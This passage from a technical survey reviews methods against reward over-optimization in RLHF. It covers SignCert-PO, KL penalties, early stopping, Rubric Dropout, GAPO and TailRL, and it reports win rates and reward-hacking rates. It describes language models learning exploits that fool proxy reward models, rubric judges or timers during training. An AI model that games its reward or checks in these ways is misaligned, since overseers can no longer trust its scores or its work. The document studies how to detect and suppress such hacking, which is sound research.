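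Applying the worst case to the sum of a group's advantages does not help either, because that sum is 0 whatever the reward model's weights are. Using a separate error for each response avoids both problems but makes the method more cautious than necessary, because no single set of weights could produce every response's worst case at once. A version with one shared error that still separates positive from negative advantages would be less cautious, but it has no simple formula.

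### Results on summaries and instructions

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. They used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, a proxy reward model of the same size as the policy, and eight responses per prompt. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies on summaries and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies. The table gives win rates against mostly human-written reference answers, as judged by the gold model.

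| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 90.2% | 32.6% | 46.9% |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
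| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 91.8% | 47.9% | 52.3% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. Its lead was largest on Pythia 1B, where training with Dr. GRPO led to severe reward hacking, and on the smaller AlpacaFarm model, where Dr. GRPO ended below its starting point. The lead over Dr. GRPO was only 1.6 points with Qwen 3B on summaries, and it was similar in a later test with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy (89.0% against 87.3%). Only the first two columns are averages over three seeds for every method, so small differences elsewhere could be noise.

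On Qwen 1.5B summaries, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr. GRPO and clearly worse than BSPO, which penalizes only tokens outside the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proves that BSPO's policy keeps improving until it is the best one within the region that data covers, assuming the proxy is reliable there. Perhaps the Qwen proxy came closer to meeting that assumption than the Pythia one. But BSPO was inconsistent and did worse than Dr. GRPO in four of the six settings. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

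The ranking on Pythia 1B held when Gemma 3, a language model from a different family, replaced the gold model as judge. SignCert-PO's summaries won 43.7% of comparisons with the references, AdvPO's won 25.1%, and Dr. GRPO's won 13.3%. The outputs were still far from good. One sample summary of a post about dating was readable but ended in a run of anxious questions and "Help!", while the ensemble's version repeated "help" a dozen times.

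SignCert-PO also adds little computation, because it uses features the reward model has already computed. A training step on Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds with either SignCert-PO or Dr. GRPO, 9.9 with BSPO, and 10.9 with AdvPO.

### Fewer errors without better answers

Ono and colleagues tested whether the radius identifies unreliable signs. They scored eight summaries for each of 500 posts, added random noise to all of the reward model's parameters, and recorded which advantages kept their sign. How often an advantage kept its sign had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its radius. Signs with a larger radius also agreed more often with the gold model's. The derivation covers only errors in the last layer, and a smaller error spread across the whole network can flip a sign. The correlation suggests that this simplification does little harm.

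They also tracked how often the proxy and gold models ranked two of the policy's current responses the same way. In a group of two, a ranking error is the same as a sign error. The next table shows each quantile's average agreement over training and its final win rate on summaries.

| Quantile | Pythia 1B agreement | Pythia 1B win rate | Qwen 1.5B agreement | Qwen 1.5B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
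| Dr. GRPO | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

With Dr. GRPO, the Pythia proxy misranked 47% of pairs, which is almost as bad as guessing. The weighting reduced such errors for both models but did not reliably improve the summaries. At a quantile of 0.1, the Pythia proxy's agreement rose by almost 8 points while the win rate stayed the same. For Qwen, every increase in the quantile improved agreement and lowered the win rate. The Qwen proxy was right about two thirds of the time without the weighting, so reversing a large share of its signs probably discarded a lot of good information.

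The table also shows that changing the quantile alone moved the Pythia win rate from 20.3% to 60.0%. Ono and colleagues chose the quantile by the win rate under the gold model on the evaluation prompts. They tuned the other methods the same way, so the comparison is fairly even, but someone without a gold model would not know to use a quantile of 0.4 for one model and 0.1 for the other.

### Early stopping, KL penalties and more data

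On Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO's summarization win rate peaked at 55.8% in the middle of training and fell to 21.0% by the end. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%, while DPO peaked at 52.3%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have recovered most of SignCert-PO's lead. But SignCert-PO's higher peak suggests that it did more than prevent a late collapse, and it reached a comparable or better gold reward at a fraction of the KL divergence.

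Strengthening Dr. GRPO's KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the policy's gold reward did not reach SignCert-PO's peak. SignCert-PO also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 on Pythia 1B.

Keeping the reward model up to date worked almost as well as the weighting. When Ono and colleagues retrained the proxy on the policy's new responses during training, Dr. GRPO reached 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO raised this to 62.3%, only slightly more than SignCert-PO achieved without retraining.

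The method had less to correct when there was more preference data, though the trend on Pythia 1B was uneven. The table uses the best quantile for each amount of data.

| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | +39.0 |
| About 600,000 | 63.3% | 68.0% | +4.7 |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | +22.7 |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | −8.0 |

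Ono and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks with more data and that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. The last row is an exception, although they found that the proxy had overfitted by then. On Qwen 1.5B, the difference never exceeded 1.6 points in either direction.

### Small advantages and errors of magnitude

In practice, SignCert-PO mostly discounts small advantages. Ono and colleagues sorted Pythia 1B's responses by weight and found that the advantage's magnitude varied strongly from the lowest weights to the highest, while the feature distance stayed fairly flat. They then weighted each response by the size of its advantage alone and reached a win rate of 54.3%, keeping about 85% of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO.

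This result is some evidence against the idea that anomalously large advantages are the main danger. The simpler version gives large advantages the most weight, yet it still prevented most of the damage. On this task, the policy apparently went wrong largely by learning from many small differences that the reward model could not measure reliably. The result may not carry over to rewards with extreme outliers, because the simpler version would give the exploit in the running example the highest weight of all eight responses.

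SignCert-PO also tests only for wrong signs, not errors of magnitude. Suppose the response scoring 20 had a true quality of 3.5 instead of 0. Its correct advantage would be about +0.6, so its actual advantage of +15 would have the right sign but be about 27 times too large. Even a perfect test for wrong signs would let the update reinforce this response at full strength, and the policy would learn to prefer it to the honest response scoring 5.

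## Do these methods suppress exploits or slow all learning?

A drop in exploits may mean only that training has slowed. The update rule shows what slowing alone would look like and which experiments could detect suppression specific to exploits.

### A constant factor changes only the speed

Let $g(\theta)$ be the policy gradient at parameters $\theta$. Gradient ascent in very small steps follows

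$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g(\theta).$$

Multiplying every advantage by a positive constant $c$ changes the training equation from $d\theta/dt = g(\theta)$ to $d\theta/dt = c\,g(\theta)$. If $\theta(t)$ solves the original equation, then $\theta(ct)$ solves the new one, because its derivative is $c\,g(\theta(ct))$. The policy therefore passes through the same parameter values at $c$ times the speed. With $c = 0.2$, it takes 500 steps to reach the policy that ordinary training reaches after 100, including any exploits that policy has learned. The path also stays the same if $c$ varies over time, as long as it is the same for all responses to all prompts at any given moment.

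Most language models train with the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels even the change in speed. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

A constant factor multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equally, so it cancels, apart from the effect of the tiny $\varepsilon$. Gao and colleagues used this property to argue that rescaling their reward models would probably not have affected training.

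There are two exceptions. A KL penalty does not shrink along with the advantages, so scaling them down strengthens the penalty relative to the reward, as min-max scaling did. Adam also does not undo a reduction that affects only one batch, because its $v$ averages over many batches. In general, a method changes the training path only if it changes relative weights between responses, between prompts, or between the reward and a penalty. To suppress exploits in particular, it has to weaken them relative to honest responses.

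Each row below shows the running example after one update, with the step size chosen so that the KL divergence between the updated and starting policies is exactly 0.1 nats. Before the update, the exploit has a probability of 12.5% and expected true quality is 2.5.

| Advantages computed from | Exploit's probability | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, multiplied by any constant | 29.2% | 2.09 |
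| Scores capped at 6 | 24.4% | 2.50 |
| PAR with a reference of 3 | 23.0% | 2.58 |
| Lowest score from five reward models | 16.4% | 2.89 |
| Honest responses only, exploit dropped | 11.3% | 3.06 |
| Correct reward | 5.3% | 3.17 |

The top row covers ordinary training, a lower learning rate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the median with the MAD. With only one prompt, they all give the same policy at the same distance. With the cap, what the policy learns about honest responses just offsets the growth of the exploit.

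A bound from Aouad and colleagues helps interpret the last row. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at KL divergence $K$ can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$, and the smallest of these limits is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Here $\sigma$ is 1.5, so no method could raise true quality by more than about 0.67 at this KL divergence. Using the correct reward raises it by almost exactly that amount.

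### Comparisons that separate the two

A method that only slows learning should match ordinary training in each of these comparisons:

- gold reward when both runs have reached the same proxy reward
- gold reward when both runs are at the same KL divergence from the starting model
- the highest gold reward that each run reaches at any checkpoint
- final gold reward, when the ordinary run uses a lower learning rate or stops early

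All four have weaknesses. The first has to use the raw proxy score, since some methods change the reward. The second works best between runs that share an optimizer and a reward model. The third needs a gold evaluator to pick the checkpoint, and it favors the run whose scores fluctuate more. The last requires extra training runs but is the most direct, because a lower learning rate also averages out some sampling noise and so includes every benefit of slower learning.

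These experiments can show what happened on one task, but they can't establish a guarantee, which Moya and colleagues proved impossible for a fixed verifier without correctness labels.

When an exact check exists, experimenters can also count exploits and correct answers separately. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking under verifiers, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One intervention lowered the reward for detected exploits from 1 to $1-p$. Others filtered exploits out of the supervised training data or used inoculation prompting, which asks for the exploit during training so that the model does not learn to use it unprompted.

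Every intervention brought hacking below 20%, but only the penalty and filtering preserved legitimate performance. Inoculation prompting suppressed the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered. All of the interventions would have looked successful if judged by hacking rate alone. Stronger penalties also cut the hacking rate on other coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

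### The template from 2022

Most of these comparisons go back to Gao and colleagues, who plotted gold reward against both KL divergence and proxy reward. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, makes the distinction precise. Setting its derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*.$$

A method that only slows training doesn't change $\alpha$ or $\beta$, while one that selectively suppresses exploits should lower $\beta$, which controls the decline. For example, if $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, reward peaks at about 55 nats. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises the peak reward by 26%.

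The two coefficients may also reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings a constant fraction of a point in true quality,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

so true quality grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to policies leaving the range of text on which the reward model was accurate. A method that only removes noise could therefore make training more efficient without preventing the later decline.

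"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted like early stopping, but it also raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence. This widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so all the other experiments ran without the penalty. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but the paper could not explain why.

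"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare different optimizers. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of only $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples, while reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy also increase divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Plotted against proxy reward, the two optimizers looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

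### What later experiments changed

Later work has weakened the conclusion that a KL penalty is no better than early stopping. In their instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, and the penalty still raised win rates by 4 to 9 percentage points across all three model sizes. Lambert also writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, contrary to the 2022 result.

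*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found the opposite ranking on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where stopping early when a detector signaled reward hacking gave better results than training with a KL penalty on the same reward model. Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their result might depend on hyperparameters, and the conflict suggests that it does.

The choice of reference model matters too. When Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference to the current policy, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1% of comparisons on summaries, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference. No fixed penalty strength matched the resets on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence. In theory, a weaker penalty should have been enough, because each stage of training multiplies a response's odds by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ stages multiply them by $e^{ir/\beta}$,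 the same as one stage with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can evidently take different paths, so we can't predict from the optimum alone how much an exploit will spread during training. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did equally well without resets.

A method can improve the performance curve without preventing an eventual decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

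SignCert-PO ended above the ordinary run's peak, so it passes the early-stopping test on one model. But it still needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

### Rubric Dropout

One experiment shows why it helps to run more than one comparison. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. At each step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same reduced rubric for all 16 responses to a prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the training responses. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to separate benchmark questions to produce the gold score. The table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

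| Criteria removed | Medical peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The runs with and without dropout have nearly the same peak scores, so dropout would add little if each run could be stopped at its peak. Its benefit is a smaller decline afterwards. On science questions, the ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the run with 50% dropout fell 16.4.

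The equal-proxy comparison is evidence against slower learning as the explanation for this pattern. At step 600, the share of criteria accepted by the training judge differed by at most 1.3 points between runs. With dropout, the gold judge accepted up to 3.6 points more on medical questions and 7.3 points more on science questions. Dropout's benefit also persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data. They ran each condition only once and did not compare dropout with a lower learning rate.

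The mechanism is less clear. Suppose criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and a response beats its group's average on that criterion by $\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the response's advantage before normalization has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2.$$

With random dropout, the mean advantage is the ordinary advantage times a constant, so the mean alone would not change the path of training. The variance depends on how the advantage is spread across criteria. At a dropout rate of 50%, a lead of 4 points from a single criterion has a variance of 4, while the same lead spread evenly over four criteria has a variance of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion. Adam may add to the effect,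 since it takes smaller steps where gradients fluctuate. GRPO complicates the argument because it divides by a different standard deviation for each reduced rubric, so the average normalized advantage is no longer exactly a constant multiple of the original.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the defense. If three criteria express one requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy can still earn credit for the same exploit. Dropping similar criteria together raised gold scores further at every model size.

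More dropout did not always help. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to half a point below ordinary training. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ most, did worse still. Its best checkpoint scored 31.0, about the same as the ordinary run's, but its later score on the medical benchmark was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for no intervention. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepted rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. Yang and colleagues think the extra weight may fall on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This shows that changing relative weights is necessary for selective suppression but can also favor the exploit.

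### Clipping and rare correct answers

The comparisons so far measure average quality, which can hide a loss of rare successes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this loss under probability-ratio clipping in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation and $c$ of $k$ responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of $(k-c)/k$.

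The probability of a lone success grows faster, so it reaches a fixed clipping limit first. Once clipping becomes frequent, rare and common successes lose their gradient at similar rates. Clipping the rare ones discards more useful information, because the model can learn from them how to solve problems it usually fails.

The proposed remedy, GAPO, gives rare successes a higher upper limit:

$$\epsilon_{\text{high}}(c) = \epsilon_{\text{low}} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\text{low}})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}.$$

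In the main experiment, the limit on the average change per token ranged from 0.3% when all eight responses were correct to 0.5% when only one was. These limits still allow large changes in the probability of a whole response. A 1,000-token answer could become about 20 times as likely under the lower limit and about 147 times as likely under the higher one.

A math model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 17.9% of AIME 2024 problems when trained with GAPO and 16.2% with a fixed upper limit of 0.5%. Late in training, the GAPO model still solved 10.9 of the 30 problems more than 5% of the time, compared with 6.7 to 8.6 for the alternatives. To test whether clipping caused the difference, Jia and colleagues took a checkpoint from step 600 of the fixed-limit run, when clipping was becoming frequent, and continued training it with each method. The share of problems solved at least once in 256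 attempts declined under the fixed limit but not under GAPO. On the easier AMC problems, GAPO scored 1.9 points lower than the fixed limit.

The experiments used answer checkers and did not measure reward hacking. With a flawed verifier, the response whose probability is allowed to increase the most could equally be the first exploit.

### Weighting rare high rewards up

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach to this whole family of defenses and strengthen unusually high rewards on purpose. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method (TailRL) maximizes

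$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that a response scores above $\tau$. Ordinary training maximizes the same integral without the logarithm. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, a reward level that the policy reaches 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one that it always reaches.

In a finite group, each reward level has one unit of credit, which the responses that exceed it share equally. For scores sorted from lowest to highest, with $r_{(0)} = 0$, the weights are

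$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N - i + 1}, \qquad \omega_{(0)} = 0,$$

and subtracting their mean gives the advantages. In the running example, only the exploit exceeds 5, so it collects all the credit between 5 and 20. Its advantage is 13.8 and the best honest response's is −1.2. The exploit's lead over that response is 12.8 times the gap between the best and worst honest responses, up from 3.75 times with raw scores.

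This weighting helps when the high scores are real. In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues started from policies that found a shortest path in about 0.01% to 1% of attempts. At 0.01%, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains such a path. TailRL learned from these weak policies, while GRPO did not learn reliably. The difference narrowed as successes became more common.

The code task is the clearest case against capping. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow C++ programs. Its reward was the speedup, or 0 if the new program failed a test. Before training, 74.4% of its rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

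| Training | Average reward | Best speedup in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Just under 1 | 0.98 |
| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 |

GRPO learned to copy the input program, which is safe and earns a reward of 1. More than 98% of its programs were correct. TailRL's programs failed more often, but the successful ones were much faster. Capping the reward at 1 would have made copying optimal.

The experiment needed a trustworthy measure of speed, so Ramasubramanian and colleagues timed the programs in a hardware simulator, where timing noise could not produce false speedups. If programs could have fooled the timer, as in CUDA-L1, TailRL would presumably have spread that exploit faster than GRPO would.

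The right weight for an outlier therefore depends on how likely it is to be real. If the response scoring 20 is a breakthrough, its correct advantage is +15, and if it is an exploit, −2.5. With a probability $q$ of a breakthrough, the expected value is

$$15q - 2.5(1-q) = 17.5q - 2.5.$$

This is positive when $q$ exceeds 1/7. Capping the advantage at 5 gives the correct expected value when $q$ is about 43%, so a designer who picks a cap is implicitly guessing $q$.

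### Which comparisons researchers have run

The final table shows the main methods' results on the four comparisons. "Better", "tied" and "worse" refer to gold reward or win rate relative to training without the method, unless otherwise noted. A dash means apparently no one has published the comparison. Best-of-$n$ results count as equal-KL comparisons because the divergence depends only on $n$.

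The biggest gaps in the evidence concern the most common methods. Researchers have tested normalization, advantage clipping and robust estimators for stability and accuracy, but have hardly ever tested whether they selectively suppress exploits. Apparently no one has run any of the four comparisons for GAA, and PAR matched but did not beat early stopping in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

| Method | Equal proxy reward | Equal KL divergence | Best checkpoint | Lower learning rate or early stopping |
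|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | — | Tied | Better | Worse than early stopping in one test |
| Reward clipping with running statistics | — | — | Tied | Worse than early stopping |
| Log-sigmoid centering | — | Better | Slightly better | Worse than early stopping |
| PAR | Better than a stronger KL penalty | — | Tied | Tied with early stopping |
| Dividing advantages by their standard deviation | — | — | — | — |
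| Clipping advantages | — | — | — | — |
| Medians and other robust estimators | — | — | — | — |
| GAA | — | — | — | — |
| Gradient penalty | — | — | Better | Better, with a higher best learning rate |
| Reward-model ensembles | — | Better with best-of-$n$ | Worse than PPO in one test | — |
| BSPO | — | Better than KL penalties | Worse than PPO in one test | — |
| Probabilistic reward model | — | — | Better | — |
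| Pessimistic reward model | — | — | — | — |
| DRRO | — | Better | Better | — |
| SignCert-PO | — | Better | Better | Better than early stopping |
| Rubric Dropout | Better | — | Nearly tied | — |
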